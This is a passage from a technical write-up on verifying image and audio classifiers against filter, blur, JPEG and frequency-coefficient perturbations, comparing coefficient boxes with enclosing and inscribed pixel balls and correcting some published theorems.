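H_k = (1 + 2 cos(kπ/N)) / 3.

With four pixels, the gains H_k are 1, 0.805, 0.333 and −0.138, so the average brightness is unchanged and the fastest alternation nearly vanishes. Blurring changes coefficient k by (H_k − 1) · X_k, which depends on how much of that frequency the original image contains. Blurring the ramp changes no coefficient by more than 0.087, but the same blur changes one coefficient of the stripes (0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2) by 0.631. A single e that covers the blur for both images must therefore be at least 0.631, about seven times the value required for the ramp alone.

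Limits computed separately for each image would remove this waste but would still describe too large a set. As a blur gets stronger, all the coefficients change together. A box also contains images that no such blur can produce, in which one frequency is fully blurred and the next is untouched.

### Blur with one strength parameter

The better description is a line. Write P ∗ x for the image x after filtering with kernel P, and let z between 0 and 1 be the strength. The partly blurred image is

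x + z · (P ∗ x − x).

Convolution multiplies weights by pixels, which would be hard for a verifier to handle if both could vary. Here the pixels are fixed, so P ∗ x is a known image and the expression is linear in z. Its coefficients are X_k + z · (H_k − 1) · X_k.

Brückner and Lomuscio derive the line from the kernel. They write each kernel entry as az + b and choose a and b so that the kernel does nothing at z = 0 and equals the target at z = 1. For a 3-by-3 motion blur at 45 degrees, the centre entry is 1 − 2z/3, the other two entries on the diagonal are z/3, and the rest are zero. In general, a kernel may depend on m parameters,

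K = A_1 z_1 + … + A_m z_m + B,

and by linearity the filtered image is

x ∗ K = (x ∗ A_1) z_1 + … + (x ∗ A_m) z_m + x ∗ B.

Building the prepended layer thus takes m + 1 ordinary convolutions with constant matrices. The first m results become its weights, and the last becomes its bias. Unlike the fixed cosine patterns that serve as weights in the additive case, these weights depend on the image, so the user must recompute them for each image, though this takes little work.

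Strength z controls how much of the blurred image is mixed into the sharp one, not how wide the blur is. At z = 0.5 the layer produces an even mixture of the sharp image and the fully blurred one, whereas a camera that shakes half as far produces a narrower blur. A certificate for a 9-by-9 box blur at every strength does not cover a 3-by-3 box blur, because no mixture of the sharp image and the 9-by-9 blur produces the narrower one. Several parameters could cover several widths at once. But if each parameter ranges from 0 to 1 independently, the strengths can add up to more than 1 and give the centre pixel a negative weight, so the verifier has to cover some filters that are not blurs.

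### Verified rates for blur and sharpening

Brückner and Lomuscio tested box blur, sharpening and motion blur at four angles, with kernels of 3, 5, 7 and 9 pixels on a side. For each, they let z range from 0 to a maximum strength of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The table gives the number of cases verified at maximum strength 1. The first number in each cell is out of 45 cases for three small fully connected networks that classify MNIST handwritten digits, and the second is out of 50 for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

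| Perturbation | 3 × 3 | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur | 44 / 32 | 36 / 22 | 20 / 14 | 9 / 10 |
| Sharpening | 45 / 46 | 45 / 43 | 43 / 40 | 43 / 40 |
| Motion blur, 0° | 44 / 42 | 42 / 30 | 33 / 24 | 26 / 19 |
| Motion blur, 45° | 44 / 40 | 41 / 26 | 30 / 21 | 16 / 17 |
| Motion blur, 90° | 44 / 42 | 44 / 34 | 39 / 21 | 36 / 17 |
| Motion blur, 135° | 42 / 35 | 31 / 23 | 22 / 19 | 13 / 21 |

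The verifier settled all these cases with a proof or a counterexample, and no run reached the 1,800-second limit. Since the layer represents the line exactly, each counterexample is an actual filtered image. The low numbers on the right therefore reflect weak networks rather than loose bounds. A batch of 50 ResNet-18 cases took between about one and four hours.

The number of verified cases depends on blur strength as well as kernel size. With a 9-by-9 box blur, the ResNet-18 count falls from 46 at strength 0.2 to 43, 37, 22 and then 10 at full strength. The count cannot rise along this sequence because each range of strengths contains the one before. It can rise with kernel size, though. For motion blur at 135 degrees, the ResNet-18 count rises from 19 to 21 between the two largest kernels.

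Sharpening did far less harm than blurring. Brückner and Lomuscio attribute this to blur destroying information while sharpening emphasises edges. The size of the change does not seem to explain the difference. At low frequencies, the 3-by-3 sharpening kernel raises a coefficient by about three quarters of the amount that the 3-by-3 box blur lowers it. Box blur at strength 0.8 is therefore roughly comparable in size to full sharpening, but 37 ResNet-18 cases were verified under that blur and 46 under full sharpening. A coefficient limit of −e to e covers changes in both directions, so if a network fails only when a frequency gets weaker, that limit cannot certify it for the harmless direction either.

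### The cost of separate pixel intervals

Mziou-Sallami and Adjed introduced the interval method that Brückner and Lomuscio used as their baseline in the 2022 paper *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks*. The method bounds each pixel by the smallest and largest values in its neighbourhood. Any averaging filter of that size, meaning one whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1, keeps each pixel within these bounds. Mziou-Sallami and Adjed then passed the intervals to DeepPoly, a bound-propagation verifier.

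Mziou-Sallami and Adjed tested small fully connected and convolutional networks on 50 MNIST images and 100 CIFAR-10 images. Even with the smallest filters, DeepPoly verified between 0% and 30% of the correctly classified images. Mziou-Sallami and Adjed concluded that all the networks were sensitive to filtering, but this does not follow. DeepPoly is an incomplete verifier, so it can fail to verify an image even when no counterexample exists. Also, even a real counterexample within the intervals need not be a filtered image.

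Brückner and Lomuscio's rerun of this method, which verified nothing, left open how much of the failure came from the intervals and how much from covering so many filters at once. The four-pixel example can separate the two. Take the ramp again, with the classifier whose margin is x_1 − x_2 + x_3 − x_4 + 0.5, and mirror the pixels at the edges. Let a filter give weight p to the left neighbour, q to the pixel itself and r to the right neighbour. The margin of the filtered ramp works out as

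0.1 + 0.2(p + r).

The margin is never below 0.1 under any three-pixel averaging filter, so the classifier is robust to all of them. However, the margin can fall to −0.3 within the neighbourhood intervals, which are 0.2 to 0.4, 0.2 to 0.6, 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.8. It reaches that value only if the second pixel takes the value of its right neighbour and the third takes the value of its left, which no single filter can do. In this example, the whole drop below 0.1 comes from letting each pixel have its own filter.

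A verifier can also keep this generality without using intervals. A 3-by-3 kernel has nine weights, and the filtered image is linear in them, so nine inputs are enough to describe every 3-by-3 averaging filter applied to a 784-pixel MNIST image. The weights must add up to 1, a constraint that a star set can express but a box cannot. Brückner and Lomuscio's formula allows all nine parameters, although they tested only one. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* warns that letting the weights vary without this constraint may produce spurious counterexamples, and its tool, VeriS, also varies only a single strength parameter.

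### Filters on sound

Audio engineers often use filters, and microphones and rooms act as filters too. VeriS handles low-pass filters (which weaken high frequencies), high-pass filters (which weaken low ones), and echoes. An echo adds a delayed copy of the signal. If the copy has half the original's strength, the gain varies between 0.5 and 1.5 depending on the frequency. All of these are convolutions, so they can be described in terms of gains, but the tool's time-warping can't, because it turns a wave of one frequency into a mixture of others.

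Robustness to the filters depended heavily on the type of signal. For networks that recognise spoken commands, VeriS proved robustness in all 360 problems with filter strengths up to 0.1. With strengths up to 1, it proved robustness in 296 of 360 and found 45 counterexamples. For networks that classify heart recordings, proofs fell from 248 to 77 out of 288 with the same increase in strength, and counterexamples rose from 5 to 174. The paper suggests that filtering leaves the structure of speech intact but alters heart signals considerably. It counts both proofs and counterexamples among the 94% of filter problems it reports as solved.

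Also in 2026, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, studied filters with many more degrees of freedom. Their networks take a mel spectrogram, a grid of a sound's energy in each frequency band at each moment. The attack multiplies each band by a gain between 1 − ε and 1 + ε that stays constant over time, as the effect of a microphone or a room roughly would. It chooses 128 gains for a transformer called PaSST and 64 for a convolutional network called CNN14.

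Searching for harmful gains with repeated gradient steps lowered accuracy on all three datasets tested (environmental sounds, spoken words and musical instruments), even for small ε. The gradient search did significantly better than random search for every combination of model and dataset except CNN14 on the instruments. Adversarial training improved robustness but slightly reduced accuracy on clean sounds and took up to ten times as long as ordinary training.

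The search misses some harmful filters. At ε = 1 the attacker may set every gain to zero and silence the recording, yet neither search method found this filter reliably. One possible reason is that the update sums the network's sensitivity over time without weighting each moment by its energy, whereas the exact gradient with respect to a gain would include that weighting. Because the search can miss the worst filter, the reported accuracies are only upper limits on accuracy under that filter, as Dettmer and colleagues note. They name formal guarantees against filters as future work.

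Verifiers can already accept their perturbation set as input. The recording is constant, so the filtered spectrogram is linear in the gains, and the gains form a box. VeriS does part of what they ask for, but with one strength parameter and much smaller networks. Input splitting is impractical with 64 or 128 independent gains, and a verifier must also find useful bounds for a large transformer.

If a network takes the logarithm of the spectrogram, a filter that multiplies a band by h adds log h to the band's logarithm, whatever the sound. The user can therefore describe the filter with the same limits for every recording, as long as ε stays below 1.

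### Amplitudes from a second image

The phases of an image's Fourier coefficients largely determine where edges and outlines fall. The amplitudes carry much of its brightness, contrast and texture. To make a daytime photograph look more like night, the interpolation module in the encoding layer therefore keeps its phases φ_k and moves its amplitudes A_k towards the amplitudes B_k of a night photograph:

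((1 − α) · A_k + α · B_k) · e^(jφ_k), with α between 0 and 1.

This formula is linear in α, so the set is again a line in pixel space. Where A_k is not zero, the formula multiplies the coefficient by 1 + α(B_k/A_k − 1), so amplitude mixing is a filter whose gains depend on the two photographs.

The line ends at an artificial image that combines the amplitudes of the night photograph with the outlines of the daytime picture. A real street at night also has headlights and lit windows that the daytime picture lacks, and these change the phases. The line also depends on which night photograph the user picked, so a proof for one does not cover another. Evidence about nightfall in general would need many reference images.

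### JPEG as a box with unequal sides

JPEG compression fits a coefficient box more naturally than blur does, because its main loss happens in the coefficients themselves. An encoder splits the image into 8-by-8 blocks, subtracts 128 from each pixel value (on a 0-to-255 scale), and applies an orthonormal DCT. It then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds to the nearest integer. The decoder multiplies that integer by the same step size. With a step size of 16, a coefficient of 37 is stored as 2 and decoded as 32.

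Rounding to the nearest multiple of a step q moves a coefficient by at most q/2. The standard includes an example table of steps for brightness. Halving each step gives the limits of the box, shown here with the lowest frequency at the top left:

```
  8.0    5.5    5.0    8.0   12.0   20.0   25.5   30.5
  6.0    6.0    7.0    9.5   13.0   29.0   30.0   27.5
  7.0    6.5    8.0   12.0   20.0   28.5   34.5   28.0
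  7.0    8.5   11.0   14.5   25.5   43.5   40.0   31.0
  9.0   11.0   18.5   28.0   34.0   54.5   51.5   38.5
 12.0   17.5   27.5   32.0   40.5   52.0   56.5   46.0
 24.5   32.0   39.0   43.5   51.5   60.5   60.0   50.5
 36.0   46.0   47.5   49.0   56.0   50.0   51.5   49.5
```

The first coefficient can thus move by up to 8 in either direction, and the limits for the others range from 5 to 60.5. (These limits are divided by 255 if pixels lie between 0 and 1.) The first coefficient is eight times the block's average brightness, so that average can shift by at most one level. A box with the same bound e for every coefficient would need e = 60.5 to contain the JPEG box, which would let the average shift by more than seven levels. Verifiers accept a different interval for each input, so the bounds don't have to be equal. But all 64 coefficients in each block can change, so a 32-by-32 greyscale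 image still has 1,024 free inputs, as many as it has pixels.

A certificate for this box covers many compressed versions of the image at once, whereas running the network is enough to check a single version. The certificate holds for every table whose steps are no larger than the example's. One such table halves every step, which according to the standard usually gives an image nearly indistinguishable from the source. The box can be smaller for a known image. Rounding never moves a coefficient by more than its own size, because zero is a multiple of every step. The limit is then the smaller of q/2 and |X_k|, which helps most at high frequencies, where photographs have little content and the steps are large.

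The same reasoning works backwards from a decoded file. Itier, Kucharczak and colleagues (2018), in *Interval-valued JPEG decompression for artifact suppression*, give each coefficient an interval that extends half a quantisation step on either side of its decoded value and so contains the original value. They convert these intervals into pixel intervals and search within them for an image without compression artefacts. A verifier would do better to keep the coefficient intervals, for the reason the blur example showed. A certificate over the box they form would guarantee that the network gives the decoded image and its lost original the same class.

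The box leaves out several things that JPEG software does. Colour files usually store brightness separately from two colour channels, and encoders commonly average neighbouring colour values before the DCT, a step called chroma subsampling. This can erase fine colour detail, so its effect can exceed half a quantisation step. Itier and colleagues apply their method to brightness only and report that colour artefacts remain. To account for subsampling in a certificate, the user can apply it to the known image, centre the box on the result, and include the enlargement back to full size in the encoding layer.

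Decoders also clip pixels to the range from 0 to 255, which the clipping module in the encoding layer can reproduce. Finally, they round pixels to whole numbers, which moves each pixel by up to half a level. Across a block, rounding errors can change a coefficient by as much as 4, so widening every limit by 4 covers them. This makes little difference to a limit of 60.5. At the finest quality, where every step is 1, it would raise the limits from 0.5 to 4.5, so rounding would account for most of the box.

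The half-step limit depends on the encoder. The standard specifies how a decoder multiplies by the steps, but it does not require encoders to follow the rounding rule it gives. An encoder can set some coefficients larger than half a step to zero to save space and still produce a valid file, but the decoded image may then lie outside the box.

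## Which pixel-space ball contains the perturbation set?

Most published robustness results concern pixel balls, so a certificate over a coefficient box is easier to interpret when the box is compared with a pixel ball, such as the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255. One way is to find the enclosing ball, the smallest pixel ball that contains the whole perturbation set. A proof over the enclosing ball also covers the box, and any adversarial example in the box also lies in the ball. Inferences in the other direction, such as from a proof over the box to robustness over a pixel ball, need the inscribed ball, the largest one that fits inside the box. It can be far smaller than the enclosing ball or fail to exist.

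Hanspal and colleagues prove four theorems about enclosing balls, one for each combination of transform and norm. The table gives the radii. In the second row, r limits the l2 norm of the vector of coefficient changes, instead of e limiting each change separately.

| Limit on the coefficient changes | Orthonormal DCT | DFT as they define it |
|---|---|---|
| At most e for each coefficient | l-infinity radius K·e | l-infinity radius d·e |
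| l2 length at most r | l2 radius r | l2 radius √D·r |

The number K depends on the mask. The l2 radii are correct, although the theorems as worded are stronger than what the proofs establish. The radius d·e is correct if e bounds the modulus of each complex coefficient, but the encoding layer bounds the real and imaginary parts separately, so some pixels can change by more than d·e.

### How far each pixel can move

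The inverse DCT changes pixel i by the sum of F_ki · c_k over every k in the mask, where F_ki is the height of cosine pattern k at that pixel. No coefficient exceeds e in size, so

|change to pixel i| ≤ e · Σ |F_ki|, summed over every k in the mask.

An attacker can attain this limit exactly, by setting c_k to e wherever pattern k is positive at pixel i and to −e wherever it is negative. The box permits this choice because its coefficients vary independently. The right-hand side is therefore the pixel's reach, the furthest it can move. An l-infinity ball has one radius for all pixels, so it must accommodate the pixel with the largest reach. Hence

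K = the largest value, over all pixels i, of Σ |F_ki|,

and the smallest enclosing ball has radius K·e. This proves the DCT theorem for boxes.

*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak et al., 2024) gives a more general version of the formula. Suppose the inputs to a matrix A vary independently, input k by at most r_k. The tightest interval around each output then has a half-width equal to the corresponding entry of |A|r, where |A| contains the absolute values of A's entries. This version allows a different limit for each coefficient, which JPEG requires.

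For four pixels and a mask that keeps the first two coefficients, the heights and reaches are as follows.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pattern | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Second pattern | 0.653 | 0.271 | −0.271 | −0.653 |
| Reach | 1.153e | 0.771e | 0.771e | 1.153e |

So K is 1.153, and only the two end pixels can move that far. The enclosing ball lets the middle pixels move about 50% further than they do in any image in the set. A box with a separate limit for each pixel would have 45% of the ball's volume. For the linear classifier and brightness ramp used earlier, a proof using the enclosing ball works only for e up to 0.022, while a direct proof over the coefficient box works up to 0.13.

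K is an operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can enlarge a vector. Here the matrix is the masked inverse DCT, and both input and output are measured in the l-infinity norm. This operator norm is easy to compute because it is the largest sum of absolute values along any row. Operator norms for other pairs of norms can be much harder to compute. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) converts l2 guarantees into l-infinity ones using the operator norm that measures inputs in l-infinity and outputs in l2. Computing that norm is NP-hard in general, so the paper develops a fast algorithm for an upper bound.

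For the DCT box, even that norm is simple to compute. Because the patterns are orthonormal, every corner of the box lies at l2 distance e√d from the original image, so the smallest enclosing l2 ball has that radius. In the four-pixel example, the radius is 1.41e. A proof over either enclosing ball covers the box, so a user can choose the one that suits the available verifier.

### From 8/255 to a coefficient bound

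In practice, people usually start from a pixel radius and choose e so that the enclosing ball has that radius. Hanspal and colleagues do this for the familiar radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255. With the DCT, e is the pixel radius divided by K.

In two dimensions, the height of a pattern at a pixel is its vertical height times its horizontal height. If the mask is a square block of the m by m lowest frequencies, the sum of absolute heights therefore factorises, and K is the square of the corresponding number for a single row. For a row of 32 pixels, that number is

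s_m = √(1/32) + √(2/32) · Σ cos(kπ/64), summed over k from 1 to m − 1.

This formula uses the angles for the first pixel. Edge pixels have the largest sums because every low-frequency cosine pattern is close to its peak at the edge of the image. For m = 3, the formula gives 0.177 + 0.25 × (0.9988 + 0.9952) = 0.675, and squaring this gives K = 0.456.

The next table covers one 32-by-32 channel and an enclosing ball of radius 8/255. The last two columns use brightness steps of 1/255. A colour image has the same K if the transform treats each channel separately, because a pixel value then depends only on coefficients from its own channel.

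| Lowest frequencies free | K | e | Average pixel's reach | Largest uniform brightness shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 1.004 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 9 (3 × 3) | 0.456 | 0.0688 | 4.3 | 0.55 |
| 25 (5 × 5) | 1.364 | 0.0230 | 3.9 | 0.18 |
| 49 (7 × 7) | 2.721 | 0.0115 | 3.8 | 0.09 |
| All 1,024 | 26.46 | 0.0012 | 8.0 | 0.01 |

With one free coefficient, the attacker can only raise or lower the brightness of the whole channel, and every pixel can change by the full 8 steps. With nine free coefficients, only the four corner pixels can change that much. The average pixel can change by up to 4.3 steps, and the most constrained pixels by up to 2.4. The furthest image in the nine-coefficient box is at an l2 distance of 0.21 from the original, compared with 1.004 for the corners of the pixel ball.

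K is set for an attacker who uses every permitted coefficient at once to push a single pixel, so each coefficient's allowance shrinks as the mask grows. The last column shows that an attacker with one free coefficient can brighten the whole image by eight steps, while an attacker with nine cannot brighten it by even one. Although the masks are nested, none of the calibrated boxes contains another, so a certificate for the nine-coefficient box does not cover the one-coefficient box.

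How to read a graph of verified accuracy against the number of free coefficients depends on whether the user fixes e or the pixel radius. With e fixed, each larger mask gives a larger set, so true robustness can only fall or stay the same. With the pixel radius fixed, true robustness could rise as the mask grows, because a network that fails under a uniform shift of eight steps may be safe under every combination of much smaller waves. A user who cares about a specific change in lighting should therefore set e from the size of that change instead of from a pixel radius.

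When all 1,024 coefficients are free, every pixel has the same reach again. The 32 cosine patterns take the same absolute values at each pixel of a row, only in a different order, so the sums are equal. The resulting K is 26.46, only slightly more than a random rotation would give. Krukowski and colleagues show that if one rotates a cube at random in n dimensions, the smallest box that contains it and has edges along the original axes is about 0.80√n times as wide as the cube, which is 25.5 times for n = 1,024.

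They call this growth the wrapping effect, a term from work on differential equations, and show that it compounds. Several random rotations in a row amount to one rotation, so the true growth is still about 0.80√n, but IBP draws a new box after every layer and multiplies the width by that factor each time. They avoid the problem in linear layers by using affine arithmetic, which stores a set as a centre plus variable multiples of fixed directions, much like NNV3's star sets.

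### Two ways to get K wrong

The explicit formula that Hanspal and colleagues print for K is for a single row of D pixels:

K = the largest value, over i, of |M_0|/√D + √(2/D) · Σ |M_j cos(jπ(i + ½)/D)|,

where M_j is 1 if the mask permits coefficient j and 0 otherwise. Their general theorem also covers images, but this formula does not give the right answer if D is the number of pixels in a two-dimensional channel. With D = 1,024 and the nine lowest frequencies, it yields 0.385 instead of 0.456. A user who calibrated with that value would choose an e of 0.0815, and the corner pixels could then move by 9.5 steps instead of 8.

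The discrepancy arises because a two-dimensional pattern can peak in both directions at once. Where both frequencies are non-zero, its height can approach 2/32, or 0.0625, whereas a pattern in a single row of 1,024 pixels never exceeds √(2/1,024), or about 0.044. The safest approach is to build the actual inverse transform, keep the columns that belong to the mask, and sum the absolute values in each row.

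When the coefficients have different limits, the enclosing radius is the largest value over pixels i of Σ_k |F_ki| · e_k, where e_k is the limit on coefficient k. For the JPEG box built from the standard's example table, the pixel in the second row and second column of each block can change by up to 222 brightness steps, so any pixel ball that contains the box must have a radius of at least 222/255. An interval of that radius around any pixel value from 33 to 222 includes every value from 0 to 255. A certificate over such a ball would have to cover almost every possible image, so in practice a JPEG user has to work with the coefficient box directly.

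The figure of 222 is for the case where all 64 rounding errors are at their maximum and all push one pixel in the same direction. Real compression errors rarely align this well, but a deterministic certificate has to cover the worst case.

### Why the Fourier radius looks so much larger

Hanspal and colleagues leave their inverse DFT unscaled, so each entry of its matrix has modulus 1. A coefficient change of modulus at most e therefore moves any pixel by at most e, and d such changes move it by at most d·e. The top-left pixel reaches this limit, because every wave equals 1 there and the attacker can change all d coefficients by e. This proves the DFT theorem for boxes.

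If the attacker can choose each coefficient's phase freely, they can reach the same limit at any other pixel by shifting each wave so that its crest falls there. The Fourier ball is therefore tight at each pixel individually, while the DCT ball is usually tight only in the corners.

For nine coefficients, the DFT radius is 9e and the DCT radius is 0.456e. Most of this gap comes from normalisation, meaning where each definition puts its scaling factor. The Python library NumPy offers three choices, which lead to these values for nine coefficients in a 32-by-32 channel:

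| Factor on the inverse DFT | NumPy setting | l-infinity radius | e for 8/255 | l2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "forward" | 9e | 0.0035 | 32r |
| 1/√D | "ortho" | 0.281e | 0.112 | r |
| 1/D | "backward" (default) | 0.0088e | 3.57 | r/32 |

Each value of e in the fourth column describes the same set of images in different units. With the orthonormal setting, the Fourier radius is smaller than the DCT radius because an orthonormal complex wave has modulus 1/32 at every pixel, whereas a cosine pattern can peak at almost 2/32. Even with this setting, the comparison is imperfect because a three-by-three Fourier block contains waves with zero or one full cycle in each direction, while a three-by-three DCT block also contains half-cycles.

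The conventions are easy to mix up. Hanspal and colleagues derive their theorems for an unscaled inverse, but they report checking their module against NumPy's inverse function, which divides by D by default. The two agree only if the test changes that setting or compensates for the factor. Someone who calculated e from d·e and then used the default inverse would certify a network against perturbations 1,024 times too small, and nearly every network would look robust. A simple test is to set the zero-frequency coefficient to e and the rest to zero, then confirm that every pixel changes by e.

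The DCT in SciPy, another Python library, has a similar problem. Its default type II transform is not orthonormal, so neither K as defined here nor the unchanged l2 radius applies unless the user sets the normalisation to "ortho". The default also scales the zero frequency differently from the others. For a single row of pixels, applying the same limit to all of SciPy's default coefficients restricts the orthonormal zero-frequency coefficient to 0.71 times the range of the rest, so the perturbation set is not a cube even when every coefficient is free.

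### Discs and squares in the complex plane

The DFT theorem assumes that each coefficient's change stays within a disc of radius e in the complex plane. The encoding layer bounds the real and imaginary parts separately, so it allows any change within the square around that disc. At the square's corners, the change has modulus 1.41e.

The extra area lets pixels move beyond the theorem's radius. Let R and I be the real and imaginary parts of one coefficient's change. At a pixel where the corresponding wave has angle θ, the change is

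R cos θ − I sin θ.

For a wave that completes one cycle across the image, θ is 45 degrees at the pixel an eighth of the way across. With R = e and I = −e, that pixel changes by 1.41e, although the theorem gives a radius of e for a single coefficient.

For several coefficients, the reach of a pixel is e times the sum of |cos θ_k| + |sin θ_k| over the mask. In a 32-by-32 channel with the nine lowest frequencies free, the largest reach is 11.73e, 30% more than 9e. An e chosen using the theorem to match 8/255 therefore allows pixel changes of up to 10.4/255. The excess depends on the mask and the image size, but never exceeds 41%, because |cos θ| + |sin θ| is at most √2.

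A certificate over the square is still sound for the disc, but the mismatch between the two affects comparisons with pixel results. A proof over the pixel ball of radius 8/255 does not cover the whole Fourier box, so a counterexample from the box may lie outside that ball.

A user who needs the box to fit inside the pixel ball can either divide e by √2, which is safe for every mask, or compute the largest reach and divide the pixel radius by it. For nine coefficients, the second method gives e = 0.0027 instead of 0.0035. Both methods exclude some coefficient values that the original disc allowed.

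### Limits on l2 length

One line of algebra confirms that the inverse DCT preserves l2 length:

‖F^T c‖² = c^T F F^T c = c^T c = ‖c‖².

With an orthonormal transform, coefficient changes of l2 length at most r produce pixel changes of length at most r, and some have length exactly r. So r is the enclosing radius for any mask with at least one free coefficient. In the unscaled inverse DFT, each wave consists of D numbers of modulus 1, so its length is √D. Different waves are orthogonal, so the transform multiplies every length by √D, which is 32 for a 32-by-32 channel.

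Hanspal and colleagues state these two theorems more strongly. They write that the images produced by the masked coefficient ball are equal to the pixel ball. For the DCT, this is true only if the mask leaves every coefficient free. Otherwise, the set is the slice of the ball that the permitted patterns span, which has d dimensions instead of D. In the four-pixel example, take the change

(0.5r, −0.5r, −0.5r, 0.5r).

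The vector equal to r times the third cosine pattern has length r, so it is in the pixel ball. But the mask excludes that pattern, so the vector is not in the perturbation set. The DFT theorem needs the same correction.

The published proofs compare only lengths. They show that no image in the set lies further away than the stated radius and that some image lies exactly that far away. So the ball contains the set, but the proofs don't establish that the two are equal. That would also require every point of the ball to come from permitted coefficients. If they were equal, a certificate for nine smooth waves would also cover all pixel noise of the same length.

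Limits on l2 length make calibration simpler. The DCT radius does not depend on the mask, so a user can set r to the desired pixel radius once and keep it for every mask. Each larger mask's set then contains the smaller masks' sets, and verified accuracies are easier to compare across masks than they are for boxes calibrated with K.

The √D rule no longer holds if the user refines the frequency grid to include waves longer than the image. These waves still have modulus 1 at each pixel, so d·e remains a valid limit when e bounds each coefficient's modulus. But the image contains only part of each wave, and these parts need not be orthogonal. For example, two very long waves are both almost constant across the image. If each has a coefficient of r/√2, the coefficient list has length r, but the waves add up to nearly 1.41r at every pixel. The pixel change has length close to 1.41√D·r, which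 is outside the theorem's ball for the ordinary grid.

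## When does a certificate on coefficients prove robustness to pixel perturbations?

A proof over a coefficient box covers a pixel ball only if the whole ball lies inside the box, and the largest such ball is the inscribed one. The box itself lies inside the enclosing ball. A proof for any of these three regions also holds for the regions inside it, and a counterexample in any of them also lies in the regions that contain it.

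| Result | Inscribed ball | Coefficient box | Enclosing ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof over the enclosing ball | robust | robust | robust |
| Proof over the box | robust | robust | open |
| Proof over the inscribed ball | robust | open | open |
| Counterexample in the inscribed ball | not robust | not robust | not robust |
| Counterexample in the box | open | not robust | not robust |
| Counterexample in the enclosing ball | open | open | not robust |

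A user can also measure the largest pixel change in a counterexample. If that change is at most 3/255, the counterexample refutes robustness over the l-infinity ball of radius 3/255, even when the ball enclosing the box it came from has radius 8/255.

### Failing to certify the enclosing ball

If a verifier fails to certify the enclosing ball, the box may still be safe, because the verifier's bound may be too loose. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a branch-and-bound example in which the network is robust but the first bound on the margin is negative. All six branches of the search reach a positive bound after two or three splits.

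Even a genuine counterexample in the ball may lie outside the box. To check whether it does, the user can apply the DCT to the perturbation and compare each coefficient with its limit.

In a few-pixel attack, the attacker may change at most t pixels, each by any amount. The set of images the attacker can produce is an extreme example of a set much smaller than its enclosing box. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) points out that the smallest pixel box around this set is the entire space of images, since any pixel could be among those changed. No useful classifier gives every image the same label, so a robustness proof over this box must fail, even for a network that resists every few-pixel attack.

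By their formula, with 20 pixels and t = 2, the box has 2.3 trillion times the volume of the attack set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the attack set. For a masked DCT box, which has no volume, the corresponding ratio is infinite.

### "Certified at 8/255"

Hanspal and colleagues calibrate a box to a pixel radius of 8/255. As the four-pixel example shows, a certificate for a box calibrated this way may not prove robustness to every pixel perturbation within that radius.

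For the earlier ramp (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) and margin x_1 − x_2 + x_3 − x_4 + 0.5, with only the first two coefficients free, an enclosing radius of 8/255, or 0.0314, requires e = 0.0272. The margin starts at 0.1 and can fall by at most 0.765e, which is 0.021, so the prediction stays the same throughout the box. But lowering the first and third pixels by 8/255 and raising the second and fourth by the same amount reduces the margin by 0.125, which makes it negative. The classifier therefore has an adversarial example at a pixel radius of 8/255, even though it is certified on the coefficient box with that enclosing radius.

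The DCT of that adversarial change is (0, −0.024, 0, −0.058). The second coefficient is within its limit, but the mask requires the fourth to be zero.

For a 32-by-32 channel with nine free coefficients, an accurate label for the certificate would give the mask (the nine lowest DCT coefficients) and the bound (a change of up to 0.0688 in each). It would mention 8/255 only as the radius of a ball that contains all of these perturbations.

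### The largest ball inside the box

A set's inscribed radius is the distance from its centre to the nearest point outside it. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) uses this to find which balls fit inside combinations of other balls. The calculation is short for a DCT box in which every coefficient can vary.

An orthonormal transform preserves l2 length, so a pixel change of l2 length at most e has a coefficient vector of length at most e. No single coefficient can exceed the length of the whole vector, so the box that limits each coefficient to magnitude e contains the l2 ball of radius e. No larger l2 ball fits, because a multiple of one cosine pattern leaves the box as soon as its length exceeds e.

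For the l-infinity norm, let every pixel change by at most ρ. Coefficient k then changes by at most

ρ · Σ |F_ki|, summed over all pixels i.

Each row of F has length 1, so the absolute values of its D entries add up to at most √D. The constant pattern reaches that limit because all its entries are 1/√D. All the coefficients therefore stay within e if ρ is at most e/√D. Beyond that radius, brightening every pixel by ρ pushes the first coefficient above e.

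If the coefficients have different limits e_k, the same argument gives

- an inscribed l2 radius equal to the smallest e_k, and
- an inscribed l-infinity radius equal to the smallest value of e_k / Σ |F_ki|.

For the JPEG box built from the standard's example table, the l2 radius is 5 brightness steps. The l-infinity radius is 0.68 of a step, set by the coefficient with no vertical variation and one full horizontal cycle across the block. A proof over this box therefore does not cover independent changes of one step per pixel, even though the box lets some pixels move by 222 steps.

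### One missing coefficient

If the mask excludes even one coefficient, the inscribed radius is zero, because every pixel ball of positive radius, in any norm, contains a small nonzero multiple of the excluded cosine pattern, and that multiple is outside the box. The radius is still zero when 1,023 of 1,024 coefficients are free and e is very large.

In *ANCER*, Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) state the corresponding rule for ellipsoids, that the length of the shortest half-axis is the radius of the largest l2 ball inside. They call one certificate superior to another only if its region is a strict superset of the other's. A coefficient certificate with a mask can therefore never be superior to a pixel certificate of positive radius, although it may cover changes the pixel certificate leaves out.

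Eiras and colleagues also compare regions by volume, using a proxy radius that, for an ellipsoid, is the geometric mean of the half-axes. But a region with a larger volume doesn't necessarily contain one with a smaller volume. For example, an ellipsoid in 1,024 dimensions with 1,023 half-axes of length 1 and one of length 0.001 has a proxy radius of 0.993, but the largest ball inside it has radius 0.001.

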